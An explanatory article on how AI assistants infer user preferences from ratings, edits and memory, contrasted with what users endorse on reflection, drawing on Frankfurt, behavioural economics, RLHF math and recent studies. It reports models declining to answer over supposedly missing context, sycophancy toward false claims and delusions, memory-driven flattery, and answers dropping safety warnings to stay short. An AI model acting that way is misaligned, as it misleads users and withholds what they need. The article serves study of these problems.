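# The gap between what users want on reflection and what AI assistants infer from their immediate feedback

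## What a user wants and what an assistant can observe

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn to write by predicting text. Prediction alone does not make a model helpful, so companies train their assistants further on people's reactions to the answers. Some of those reactions come from ordinary users, who press a thumbs-up button, ask for something shorter, or keep chatting. The system infers people's preferences from these reactions, but the inferred preferences can differ from the ones the same people would stand by if they thought the matter over or lived with the results. Philosophers and economists had studied this gap in other settings for decades before AI researchers began to look for it in chat logs.

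Nora, an invented user, writes grant applications for a small museum. In her assistant's settings, she has typed two standing instructions, which apply to all future answers: keep it short, and don't flatter me. But when the assistant asks her to rate its answers, she scores the long ones higher than the short ones, and when it tells her that her opening paragraph is unusually compelling, she presses thumbs up. She meant both the instructions and the ratings. An engineer who opens her record finds two requests and a few dozen ratings that contradict them, and has to decide what she wants.

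### Desires about desires

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt introduced terms for cases like this in a 1971 paper, "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person". A first-order desire is a desire for a thing or an experience, such as a cigarette or a compliment. A second-order desire is a desire about another desire. For example, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Free Will*, a woman who does not want to go jogging may still want to be the kind of person who wants to. The term "higher-order desire" covers second-order desires, desires about those desires, and so on.

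Frankfurt used "will" for the first-order desire that actually moves a person to act. He then defined a second-order volition, a narrower kind of second-order desire, as the desire that a particular first-order desire be one's will. Lecture notes from Pomona College explain the difference through Frankfurt's example of a doctor who wants to feel an addict's craving to understand his patients. The doctor has a second-order desire because he wants to have the craving, but he has no second-order volition in its favour because he does not want it to move him to act.

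Frankfurt's best-known case is the unwilling addict. A handout from MIT OpenCourseWare explains that he has two conflicting first-order desires, to take the drug and not to take it, and wants the second to be the one he acts on. He takes the drug anyway, and can fairly say that what moved him was "a force other than his own". The wanton addict feels the same conflict but does not care which desire wins, while the willing addict is delighted to be addicted. All three take the drug, so an observer who had only a record of their drug-taking could not tell them apart.

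Nora's request not to be flattered is ambiguous in the same way. Users often phrase this request as "be less sycophantic", where sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user more than the facts or the merits support. Nora may be making a first-order request about the assistant, because she has a deadline and praise won't help her find the paragraph a funder will dislike. She need not have any view about her own fondness for compliments. The request may also, or instead, be about herself. She may have noticed that she stops revising once somebody praises a draft, and want praise to stop having that effect on her. She would then be asking the assistant for help much as a smoker asks a friend to hide the cigarettes.

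The wording is the same in each case, but the thumbs-up means different things. If she only wanted useful criticism, her approval of a compliment is some evidence that she likes warmth more than she thought. If she wanted to be less moved by praise, the thumbs-up is the reaction she hoped to avoid, and a system that updates on it wrongly treats a lapse as a change in what she wants.

In his later lectures, *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right* (2005), Frankfurt went further and argued that merely having a desire gives a person no reason to satisfy it: "What it gives him is a problem." He must either identify with the desire and give it some place among his priorities, or dissociate himself from it and give it none. Other philosophers hold that every desire gives at least a weak reason, and on their view Nora's pleasure in praise counts for a little even if she disowns it. But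 Frankfurt also thought that people normally accept their own desires, so routinely that they hardly notice. Most thumbs-up presses probably involve no inner conflict. Critics of Frankfurt's hierarchy of desires object, among other things, that brainwashing could plant the higher-order desire.

### Stated, revealed and endorsed preferences

Economists approached the same subject by studying behaviour. A stated preference is what a person says she wants, in a survey, a setting or a request. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what she chooses, rates or does. Nora states some preferences on her settings page and reveals others through her ratings. Economists have historically trusted revealed preferences more, reasoning that what people do has more real consequences than what they say.

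In *How Are Preferences Revealed?* (2008), Beshears, Choi and colleagues argued that choices can also mislead. They distinguished revealed preferences from normative preferences, which represent a person's actual interests. The two coincide when a ten-year-old picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla, but they can differ in retirement saving. At one company, two-thirds of survey respondents said they were saving too little. A third of those undersavers planned to raise their contributions within two months, but almost none did. Similarly, 70% of smokers in the United States said they wanted to quit, and 41% had tried and failed in the previous year, stopping for at least a day.

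The paper lists five conditions that widen the gap: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and choices whose costs and benefits fall at different times. In an example of passive choice, four companies changed the default for their savings plans. Between 25% and 43% of new employees had joined within six months when they had to opt in, compared with between 86% and 96% when they had to opt out. The employees' interests probably did not change as much as their enrolment did. An assistant also has defaults, such as those for length and tone, and a user who never opens the settings page gives similarly weak evidence of preferring them.

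What Nora would want on reflection is an endorsed preference, one that a person stands by after thinking it over with the relevant facts in view. It is close to what Beshears and colleagues called an informed preference, the choice someone makes after training or education. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* offers practical tests for the same thing, based on what people choose when they have the information, when they choose actively, when they are free of biases such as overweighting the present, and when their attention is broad. The AI Safety Book's *Preferences* describes a stricter standard, the idealized preference, which a person would hold with perfect information and judgment. Nobody has either, but an endorsed preference only requires people to reconsider things, which they already do.

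Neither a stated nor a revealed preference is automatically what a user wants on reflection. Nora may have typed "keep it short" on an irritable afternoon, and might withdraw it once she saw what the short answers left out. She might also look over her record of applauding compliments and decide that she is fine with it. The economists' advice seems about right here. They would not take self-reports at face value, but they thought it would be strange to infer a person's real preferences without considering that person's own view.

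### Four sources of divergence

A user's immediate reactions can differ from the preferences she endorses on reflection for at least four reasons. More than one may affect the same click, but they call for different remedies. For example, giving a user more facts will not help if the problem is that she wants something she wishes she didn't want.

The first is order, the case of the unwilling addict: a person wants something and wants not to want it. Nora's thumbs-up for praise is the obvious example. Something similar turned up when Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, built a tool that let people donate their chat histories and see an analysis of them. The researchers were interested in how often people treat an assistant as an authority on personal questions, such as whether to leave a job or a partner. Across 140,000 prompts from 52 participants, they found that people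 underestimated how much they did this. After reading their own reports many participants were surprised and dissatisfied, and resolved to do it less. Part of that reaction is simply new information, but part of it is disapproval of a habit they had been choosing to keep up, one prompt at a time. (A resolution made on the spot is only a stated preference, of course, as the savers at that company show.)

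Timing can lead a person to ask for something other than what she wants on reflection, even if she doesn't object to any of her own desires. Suppose Nora could either learn to write a grant budget with the assistant's coaching or have it write the budget for her. Learning takes 4 units of effort on the day and brings 6 units of benefit in the next period. Beshears and colleagues use these numbers for a person who gives everything in the future half the weight of the present. A week beforehand, both the effort and the benefit are in the future, so she halves both, and learning is worth −2 + 3 = +1. On the day itself, she counts the effort in full but still halves the benefit, so learning is worth −4 + 3 = −1. She therefore plans to learn, but when the day comes she asks for the finished budget, and she does the same the next time. If she rated the assistant on each of those days, she would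 truthfully report that she was satisfied.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) addresses this problem with a formal criterion, reflective endorsement, which it defines as the degree to which a person still supports the course events took, judging by her preferences at the end of a period. The answer depends on when someone asks, so Nora may judge the same events differently after a week than after ten years of budgeting.

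Users sometimes can't tell that an answer has left out something they need. If Nora asks what a funder requires and the assistant omits the rule that disqualifies her museum, the answer looks clean and brief, and she can't mark it down for an omission she doesn't know about. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) measured this kind of loss by telling models that the user prefers short answers and counting the facts they kept. With that cue, the median answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 478 words to 84, and the share of decision-critical items it kept fell from 88% to 70%. For DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3 Flash, that share fell by about seven percentage points each. The models kept critical items better than optional ones, but in following the user's apparent preference they still left out information she would need.

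An answer can be longer and preferred without being safer. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of answers to clinical cases, the answers that won head-to-head comparisons were systematically longer than the losers, but preference was negatively associated with the safety-critical parts of the grading. Length may look like thoroughness to someone who cannot check the medicine.

The last source is the level of description. Nora asks for "concise", an abstract quality, and then judges particular texts. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied this in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* using PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people rated how much they cared about qualities such as factuality, safety and creativity, then scored answers from 21 models. People who cared more about a quality gave relatively higher scores to models that other participants perceived as strong on it. But on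 average, they did not give higher scores to answers with more of the text feature that the researchers used as a measurable proxy for that quality, such as phrases of caution for safety.

So a stated priority can be real and still not match anything a program can count. By "concise" Nora may mean "no padding", and she may find a 600-word answer concise if every sentence is necessary. In that case, the contradiction exists only in the engineer's word counts. Chen and colleagues caution that averaging over many raters could account for some of the match with perceived qualities, and they regard the level-of-description explanation as a theory that still needs a direct test.

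### What the system can see

An assistant's developers have no direct access to any of this. They have a record of what Nora typed and clicked, which contains roughly five kinds of signal:

- Ratings: a thumbs up or down, or a score, for a single answer.
- Comparisons: two answers appear side by side and she picks one.
- Edits: she deletes the third paragraph of a draft and rewrites the fourth.
- Follow-up requests: she writes "shorter, please", or puts the same question another way.
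- Continued use: she keeps chatting, comes back the next day, or closes the window.

The survey *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (2025) sorts human feedback into evaluative, corrective, guiding and implicit kinds, and includes demonstrations, in which a person shows how to do the task. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) divides follow-up messages more finely, into praise and four negative categories: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error with instructions for fixing it, and asking for something the answer left out. A developer learns more from "that's wrong, the deadline is 3 March" than from "that's wrong", because the longer message identifies the error and gives the correction. The scheme does not count it as feedback when a user just moves on to her next question.

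Most of these signals are immediate feedback, which people give during or right after an exchange, before they know its consequences. Nora, for example, rates the draft on Tuesday, but the funder doesn't decide until March.

### How reactions become a reward model

To train an assistant on such signals, developers usually need something that can score answers no human has looked at. That is the job of a reward model, a model that learns to predict which answers people will prefer. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes the standard procedure, which goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback:

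1. Developers collect prompts, each with two candidate answers.
2. A person reads both answers and picks the better one. Some projects also allow a tie.
3. Developers take a language model and alter it so that it puts out a single number, the reward, instead of text.
4. They adjust this reward model until it tends to give the chosen answers higher numbers than the rejected ones.
5. They train the assistant to write answers that earn high numbers.

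Hired annotators traditionally made the choices in step 2. A reward model that learns instead from ordinary users' reactions, such as a thumbs up, is called a user-signal model.

Step 4 needs a rule that connects scores to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the model assumes that each item has a hidden strength, and that the chance of one item beating another equals its share of their combined strength. If the strength of an answer is *e* raised to the power of its reward *r*, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

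$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If the reward model gives a long answer a score of 2 and a short answer to the same prompt a score of 1, their strengths are about 7.39 and 2.72. The predicted chance that a person picks the long answer is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction.

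Training reverses this calculation. Developers start with the choices and look for the scores that make them most probable. When the gap is 1, each person who picks the long answer pushes the gap up in proportion to 0.27, the probability the model gave the short answer. Each person who picks the short answer pushes it down in proportion to 0.73, the probability the model gave the long one. If 73 people in 100 choose the long answer, the two pushes cancel (73 × 0.27 and 27 × 0.73 are both about 19.7) and the gap stays at 1. If 90 choose it, the gap grows to about 2.2.

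The calculation uses the prompt, the two answers and which one won, but not Nora's reasons for choosing. Her standing instruction can affect the score only if developers include it in the prompt. The model treats observed choices as a noisy reflection of the underlying strengths. This is a fair assumption when people misclick or waver, because those errors cancel out over many comparisons. Beshears and colleagues, discussing averages of people's choices, wrote that the errors must average to something near zero. Their counterexample was workers who invest heavily in their own employer's stock for retirement. So many make this mistake in the same direction that averaging over the workforce does not remove it. Similarly, if raters shared a lean toward longer answers or warmer praise, more ratings would measure that lean more precisely without removing it.

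## How a correction changes an assistant's later answers

Nora's feedback can change her assistant's answers long before anyone uses that feedback to train a model. If she gets a 600-word reply and types "shorter, please", the next reply will usually be shorter. The effect on later replies, including those she gets next month, depends on where her request is kept. It may stay in the conversation. It may become a standing instruction if she copies it into her settings or the assistant's memory feature saves it. It may also enter a record that the company later uses in training, and then it affects other people too.

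### Within one conversation

A language model keeps no memory of a conversation between replies. Before each reply, the software gives it the conversation so far, up to a limit called the context window. Nora's "shorter, please" exists only as a line in that transcript, where it can influence every later answer in the same chat. She loses the correction when she opens a new chat, or when the old one outgrows the window and the software drops or condenses the earliest messages.

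An assistant can also stop following a request that is still in the transcript. Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, measured this with PrefEval, a benchmark of 3,000 pairs of preferences and questions. In their example, a user says "I don't like jazz" and later asks what to do in New Orleans. The researchers put unrelated exchanges from real chat logs between the two, and wrote the questions so that a generic answer would probably go against the preference. After ten turns, or a few pages of text, most of the models followed the preference less than 10% of the time.

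They then tried adding a reminder just before the question, a sentence telling the model to consider what the user had said earlier. For questions about restaurants on a trip, three of the stronger models followed the preference this often:

| Model | 10 turns | 10 turns, with reminder | 300 turns | 300 turns, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
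| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

At ten turns, Gemini could evidently find the preference but hadn't used it. At 300 turns, the reminder no longer helped Gemini or Claude, which suggests that they couldn't find it. Reminders also led some models to make up preferences that the user had never expressed, and often led Claude 3 Sonnet to decline to answer because it supposedly lacked the context.

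All these models date from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current assistants, although *Learning What to Share and What to Personalize* (2026) still uses the benchmark to test memory for AI agents. PrefEval also covers tastes in food, travel and shopping, not requests about style. An assistant probably follows a request for brevity for longer than it remembers a dislike of jazz, because the request applies to every answer and each short reply in the transcript is another example for the model to continue. Nora would also notice at once if the assistant stopped following her request.

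Newer requests can also override older ones. Suppose Nora opens a chat by saying that she wants to learn to write budgets herself, then asks ten times for the finished number. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) tested models on this kind of conflict between a user's immediate preference and a long-term goal. Over ten turns of pushback, the models moved from the goal toward the immediate preference. They moved further when the pushback drew heavily on the user's own language and experience than when it was generic, but mildly personalized pushback did not move them further than generic pushback.

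### Settings and memory

When Nora types a standing instruction into her settings, the software saves it word for word and typically puts it in the system prompt, a block of text that comes before her first message in every new chat. The instruction lasts until she edits it, though in a long chat the model may give it too little weight, as it does with other early text.

Memory features work differently, because the software selects what to keep. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) describe how the system extracts short snippets from a conversation, retrieves those that seem relevant when the same user returns, and formats them as text for the model to read alongside the new question. A request can be lost at any of these steps. The extractor may miss it or shorten it until its conditions disappear, and the system may later fail to retrieve it.

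Bensal and colleagues tested how this compression affects a model's answers after a user has expressed a mistaken belief. They simulated conversations containing a misconception, then asked the model a related question in a new exchange. They measured sycophancy as the share of questions the model had answered correctly without any history but now answered with the user's wrong option. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 did this 5.7% of the time when given the full earlier conversation and 41.2% of the time when given snippets from Mem0, a commercial memory system. The effect was much smaller on science questions, where the rate rose from 1.1% to 3.5%. Mem0 kept an average of 1.3 snippets from the moral conversations, and these tended to include the user's claim but omit the assistant's objections to it.

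The simulated assistant's correction had little effect unless the user accepted it. When the user rejected the correction, Mem0's rate on moral questions was 42.1%, hardly lower than when the assistant had been supportive. When the user accepted it, the rate fell to 6.9%. If style requests behave the same way, Nora can withdraw one most reliably by saying herself that it "was only for the email". The memory may never include an assistant's own remark that a particular answer needs to be long.

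Memory also helped when the stored belief was correct, turning wrong answers into right ones in 72% to 87% of the moral cases. The researchers reduced sycophancy by including the assistant's side of the conversation, or by storing a summary instead of snippets, without making the system worse at recalling facts.

Memory systems can also lead a model to accept a preference the user never had. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests for this, among other things, by asking questions that refer to plausible but false memories and checking whether the model rejects them. An assistant that fails this test might agree that Nora had always wanted one-line answers.

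### How far "shorter" reaches

A user who says "Shorter, please" could mean this answer, this kind of question, or every answer from now on. Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, a study of assistants that offer help unprompted, note that people's expectations vary with the activity and the setting. One of their sample preferences, "Keep responses brief, skip explanations", combines two requests, and a person who wants brief responses may still badly need the explanations.

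Suppose Nora makes her request after the assistant drafts a rambling thank-you email, and the memory feature records the broadest possible reading of that request, "User prefers short answers". On Thursday she asks how to get mould off the tiles in the museum's storeroom, mentioning that she has already tried bleach. To keep its answer short, the assistant suggests a vinegar-based cleaner but omits the warning that a full answer would include: she should rinse away all the bleach first, because bleach and acid together release chlorine gas.

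On Friday she asks how much overhead she can claim on a project with £40,000 of direct costs, given that the funder caps overhead at 15%. The assistant replies "£7,059". This is correct if the cap applies to the whole grant, since £7,059 is 15% of the £47,059 total. But this funder caps overhead at 15% of direct costs, or £6,000, so her application exceeds the cap by £1,059. Two lines of working would have shown her which reading the assistant had used.

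If the assistant reads the correction too narrowly, Nora sees another long email and types "shorter, please" again, but if it reads the correction too broadly, she may never notice what is missing. So it seems better to start with a narrow reading and widen it with more evidence, for instance if she shortens the next three emails as well. Her ratings may not show which reading is right, since people who ask for brevity do not always rate shorter answers higher.

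Too much caution also has drawbacks. Xuan and colleagues point out that repeated mismatches lead people to distrust an assistant's suggestions or switch them off, and a user who does want every answer short would soon tire of repeating the request. The assistant could ask once whether she means emails or everything. It could also cut padding from all its answers but keep warnings and working, although the models in *Remembered as Brief* did not make this distinction reliably.

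Designers can limit how broadly a request applies either when the system stores it or when the system retrieves it. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026), a benchmark of sycophancy that persists through an agent's memory, recommends testing filters on what enters memory, as well as retrieval that takes context into account. In Nora's case, a filter might store "prefers short emails" instead of "prefers short answers", and context-aware retrieval would leave that note out when she asks about bleach. The paper also recommends measuring how much useful personalization survives, since a filter could prevent this sycophancy by storing nothing.

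### "Stop flattering me"

Nora's other request has the same problem of scope, and it is also unclear what counts as flattery. Suppose she makes it after the assistant calls her opening paragraph unusually compelling. If the assistant interprets the request narrowly, it drops the compliment but keeps the inflated judgment behind it, and tells her that the draft is ready to send. A broad interpretation can be just as unhelpful. The assistant might withhold deserved praise, and she would then rewrite the best part of the application. It might also treat agreement as flattery. If she pastes in an email from the funder moving the deadline from 3 March to 10 March, the assistant could stick to the old date to avoid agreeing with her.

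Instructions of this kind can have large effects. In a Georgia Tech simulation reported in October 2026, an instruction not to simply agree cut delusion-validating answers by 73.8%. This matters because agreeableness that is harmless in most conversations can do real damage when a user is developing psychosis, as *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) explains. But delusions are a favourable test for such an instruction, because the right response is nearly always to withhold agreement. A model that the instruction had made contrary about everything would also score well.

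*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) looked for that side effect. Models were given factual multiple-choice questions along with a claim that contradicted their original answer, attributed either to the user or to a trustworthy source, such as an expert or a textbook. In half the cases, the model had been wrong and the claim was right. Claude Opus 5 adopted the claim 21% of the time when it came from the user and 27% when it came from the trustworthy source. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rates were 78% and 98%. Opus looked far less sycophantic with users, but it was also much less likely to change its answer when the source was trustworthy, which made it harder to correct as well as harder to mislead.

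The researchers then added system prompts telling the models not to be sycophantic. The prompts mentioned only the user, yet the models also became less willing to accept claims from reliable sources. Across the frontier models, the drop in sycophancy and the drop in willingness to accept reliable claims had a correlation of 0.87. This looks more like stubbornness than reflexive disagreement, but the result would be the same for Nora and her deadline.

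Part of the explanation seems to lie in the models' weights, the numbers they learn in training. In two small open models, the team found 1,000 weights that supported deference to the user and set them to zero. Deference fell and general abilities barely changed, but the models also accepted fewer valid corrections from reliable sources. When the team repeated the search using only examples of updating from such sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same. Repeating the original search with fresh examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%, so the two behaviours depend on some, but not all, of the same weights.

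Another of their experiments suggests that telling a model "don't try to please me" may not address why it gives in. The models followed a user's false claim about as often when only a private grader would see the answer as when the user would. If so, a model that gives in to Nora's mistake is mostly treating her unsupported claim as stronger evidence than it is. She might do better to ask it to change its answer when she offers a reason or a source, but not when she merely repeats herself. Whether models can follow that instruction without becoming stubborn is an open question, and Shapira and colleagues describe separating the two behaviours as a goal not yet met.

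They also found no consistent evidence that deferring to a user on facts shares a mechanism with overpraising the user's work or taking the user's side in personal matters. An instruction that stops an assistant from accepting wrong dates may therefore not stop it from overpraising the user's writing.

Removing all warmth also has a drawback. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) had people judge responses at five levels of validation. Trust and perceived competence rose and then fell as validation increased. These were immediate impressions, but they matter because a user who finds her assistant cold may switch the instruction off before it helps her.

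### When context works against the instruction

Nora's request not to be flattered may be stored in the same memory as her job, her opinions and her hopes for the museum. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of such material in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. Thirty-eight students used a chatbot for two weeks, making an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then asked several models for advice on personal conflicts, with and without the students' histories, and counted how often the models found no fault with the person asking.

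A memory profile condensed from the history raised this kind of agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout became more agreeable with the full conversations but not with the profile, while GPT-5.1 showed no significant change with either. The problem is therefore common, but not every model with memory has it.

Some of the increase didn't depend on the particular user. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable, and Gemini 9%, after synthetic conversations that didn't come from any of the students. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) includes a useful control, comparing answers given with the right person's profile, with the profile of someone as different as possible, and with no profile. If the wrong profile raised agreement as much as the right one, the increase would come from the presence of a profile rather than from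 information about the user.

The content of a user's profile can affect an assistant's answers even when the user doesn't press the point. *PersistBench* (2026) tests models on objective questions that never ask for an answer from the user's point of view, but with stored memories that contain strong or plainly false opinions. Models still reinforced those beliefs, flattered the identity the profile implied, or deferred to expertise the user had claimed.

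A long conversation can affect models in opposite ways. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (2026) followed Lee, a simulated user who gradually becomes convinced that the world is a computer simulation. According to Futurism's *Certain Chatbots Vastly Worse For AI Psychosis, Study Finds*, the researchers tested each model at the start of a new chat, partway through the history and after all of it. The full history ran to 116 messages. The Insider's Russian-language report, *Чат-боты Grok, ChatGPT-4o и Gemini склонны усиливать бредовые идеи в разговоре*, says that it made GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro more dangerous, but made Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant more insistent on bringing Lee back to reality. So length alone doesn't worsen a model's judgment, and some models responded to a long record of worrying messages with more care.

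### Teaching an algorithm through behaviour alone

So far Nora has been able to say what she wants. But many systems rely mainly on what people do, so a user who wants to change such a system has to behave like someone with the preferences she wants it to infer. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models this as a game between users and an algorithm that maximizes engagement. In the model, a user's deliberate side decides whether to engage with an item, and an impulsive side decides for how long.

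The paper's main example is a person who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a distracting singer. She chooses whether to start the track on offer. After that the platform plays similar tracks automatically, and impulse determines how many she hears before stopping. Call the singer's music *a* and the calm music *b*. The expected lengths of engagement are 1/α(*a*) and 1/α(*b*), and the singer's is longer. If *f*(*a*) is the probability that she starts the singer's music when the platform offers it, and she always starts the calm music, she can discourage the platform from offering the singer only if

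$$f(a) < \frac{\alpha(a)}{\alpha(b)}$$

Suppose she typically hears 10 tracks once she starts the singer and 4 once she starts the calm music. Then α(*a*) is 0.1, α(*b*) is 0.25, and the threshold is 0.4. If she gives in half the time, the platform can expect 5 tracks from offering the singer and 4 from offering calm music, so it has no reason to change. If she gives in 30% of the time, it can expect 3 tracks from the singer, so calm music becomes the better offer.

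The platform doesn't know at first which kind of listener she is. It starts from what it knows about its whole audience and revises its guess each time she accepts or refuses a track. If enough listeners share her aims, the platform may offer calm music from the start. If the singer's fans dominate, she has to refuse the tempting music outright to make herself recognizable, and she gives up some enjoyment each time. Shirali shows that this is worthwhile only for a user who looks far enough ahead:

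$$\tau > \frac{r(b)}{r(b)-r(a)}$$

Here τ is her effective horizon, roughly the number of future recommendations she takes into account, and *r* is the reward she gets from each kind of music. If calm music is worth 10 to her and the singer 9, she has to look more than 10 recommendations ahead. If the singer is worth only 5, looking more than 2 ahead is enough. The closer the singer's value is to that of calm music, the further ahead she has to look. A user whose horizon is too short listens to the singer every time, and the algorithm keeps optimizing its own objective.

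An explicit signal makes this easier. Shirali adds a button that has a small cost, *c*, and brings no direct benefit, such as an extra click to show disinterest. The required horizon becomes

$$\tau > \frac{r(b)-\left(r(a)\frac{\alpha(a)}{\alpha(b)}-c\right)}{r(b)-r(a)}$$

With rewards of 10 and 9 and a cost of 0.6, the threshold falls from 10 recommendations to 7. She can now press the button and still play the singer's music a little under 40% of the time, so she gives up less pleasure to send the same message. The advantage shrinks as the cost rises, disappearing at 3.6 in this example.

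Shirali applies the same reasoning to chatbots, including a therapy chatbot whose affirming mode keeps people talking but delays their progress. If Nora could teach her assistant only through ratings, she would have to keep marking down compliments she enjoys until the pattern was clear. Typing "stop flattering me" takes a few seconds. But the model assumes that the algorithm already knows how each type of user behaves, so it can interpret a press of the button correctly. An assistant that reads Nora's sentence still has to work out whether she means this draft, all her drafts or everything she says.

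## Why the same reactions fit different accounts of what a user wants

Suppose an engineer has only Nora's ratings, without the sentence in her settings. The assistant has shown her 100 pairs of answers about her drafts. The two answers in each pair differ only in that one praises the draft, and she has picked the flattering one 70 times. (The numbers are an illustration.) Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap in reward between the flattering and the plain answer is the logarithm of the odds:

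$$\ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85$$

The engineer could take 0.85 as the value of praise to Nora, which is the taste account. On a temptation account, praise makes an answer worse for her by 0.5, because she stops revising, but it also gives her an impulse of 1.35 to click on that answer. The model uses only the total, and −0.5 + 1.35 is 0.85, so both accounts predict 70 flattering picks in 100. A true value of 3 combined with an embarrassment of −2.15 would also predict 70.

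More ratings of the same kind would make the engineer surer of the total, 0.85. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 1.3 after 100 comparisons, and from 0.80 to 0.89 after 10,000 in the same proportion. But every split that adds up to the total would still fit equally well, so the extra ratings wouldn't help the engineer decide whether to flatter her. Pooling ratings from many users who share the impulse wouldn't remove its effect, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues analytically.

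Treating Nora as an unreliable rater doesn't help either. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes earlier methods that fit a single rationality parameter, β, which multiplies the reward gap before the model turns it into a probability. A low β means choices follow preferences only loosely. If the engineer sets β to 0.5, Nora's 70 picks imply a gap of 1.7 instead of 0.85, so she seems to like praise twice as much. Any positive β would still imply that she prefers flattery, because she chose it most of the time.

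A separate term for bias looks more promising, but for a single rater it can't separate bias from quality without a further assumption. *BA-DPO* (2026) describes an extension of the Bradley–Terry model in which a rater adds a personal bonus to every item in some group, such as flattering answers. The bonus cancels when she compares two answers from the same group, so those comparisons depend only on quality, and comparisons across groups are then used to estimate the bonus. But an engineer could add 1 to the quality of every flattering answer and subtract 1 from her bonus without changing any prediction. Choosing between these versions requires assuming, for instance, that flattering and plain answers are equally good on average, which is close to assuming the answer.

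### Goals and errors

The problem goes well beyond ratings. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by two hidden parts. The reward function *R* gives the value of each action in each situation. The planner *p* turns the reward function into behaviour, and it contains all of the person's reasoning, habits and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy π, which is what the person does in every situation, and looks for a pair that satisfies

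$$p(R) = \pi$$

They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof is short: take a planner that ignores the reward function and produces π regardless. Since they allow the observer to know the whole policy already, watching the person for longer can't help. Nora's clicks are therefore compatible with all of these:

- She wants nothing, and her clicks are pure habit.
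- She wants exactly what she clicks on, every time.
- She wants the opposite of everything she clicks on, and gets it wrong every time.

The first and last explanations are implausible, but preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule them out. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Any pair that explains Nora also generates her policy, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. But each of the three explanations above is just her policy plus a few lines of code, so all three are close to the minimum length. Reversing the sign of both parts of a pair also adds little code, so for every sensible account of Nora there is another of about the same length on which she wants the opposite.

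They also argue, though they have not proved it, that a sensible account is probably longer than the silly ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine, and a full account would have to include the size of each effect. All of the simplicity results also depend on using a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible account is the shortest.

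In their poker example, Alice holds a full house, and Bob can beat it only if he has the two remaining tens. She calls his bet. She may want the money and judge from the cards that he probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that he does have them. Calling makes sense under either goal, even though the two are opposites. Her friends could tell which goal she has by watching her play a hand in which she knew Bob's cards, but only because they already assume that she acts sensibly on what she knows.

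Armstrong and Mindermann call such beliefs normative assumptions. People must share many of these assumptions, since they often agree when they judge one another's motives. The engineer may therefore still be able to infer what Nora wants despite the theorem, but he has to add an assumption he can't get from her clicks, and he is better off knowing which one he has used.

### Modelling the errors

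*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) shows that even a few assumptions about how people go wrong can change the conclusion about what they want. It models people who discount the future hyperbolically, so that a reward *d* days away counts for 1/(1 + *d*) of its value. Like Nora with her grant budget, such people make plans and abandon them when the day comes. A naive planner doesn't foresee this change of mind, while a sophisticated planner does and arranges things to avoid it.

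The researchers put these planners on a small map where the shortest route to a vegetarian café passes a donut shop. The naive planner sets out for the café and ends up eating donuts, while the sophisticated one takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Their algorithm works backwards from the observed routes. It considers many possible planners, with different tastes, beliefs, discount rates and amounts of random error, and weights each by how likely it would be to take those routes.

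In one test, the same person ate donuts on two of three trips and took the long way round to the café on the other. The algorithm assigned a 0.59 probability to her preferring the café. A version that did not allow for time inconsistency inferred that she preferred donuts, and could explain the café trip only as noise. Of 50 people shown the same trips, 54% also thought she preferred the café.

This inference rests mostly on the detour, and a list of ratings contains no comparable evidence. Nora's standing instruction is probably the closest equivalent because, like the walker, she went to some trouble in advance to avoid something she tends to choose when it is in front of her. An engineer who interprets her 70 clicks in light of that instruction is making the same kind of inference as Evans and colleagues.

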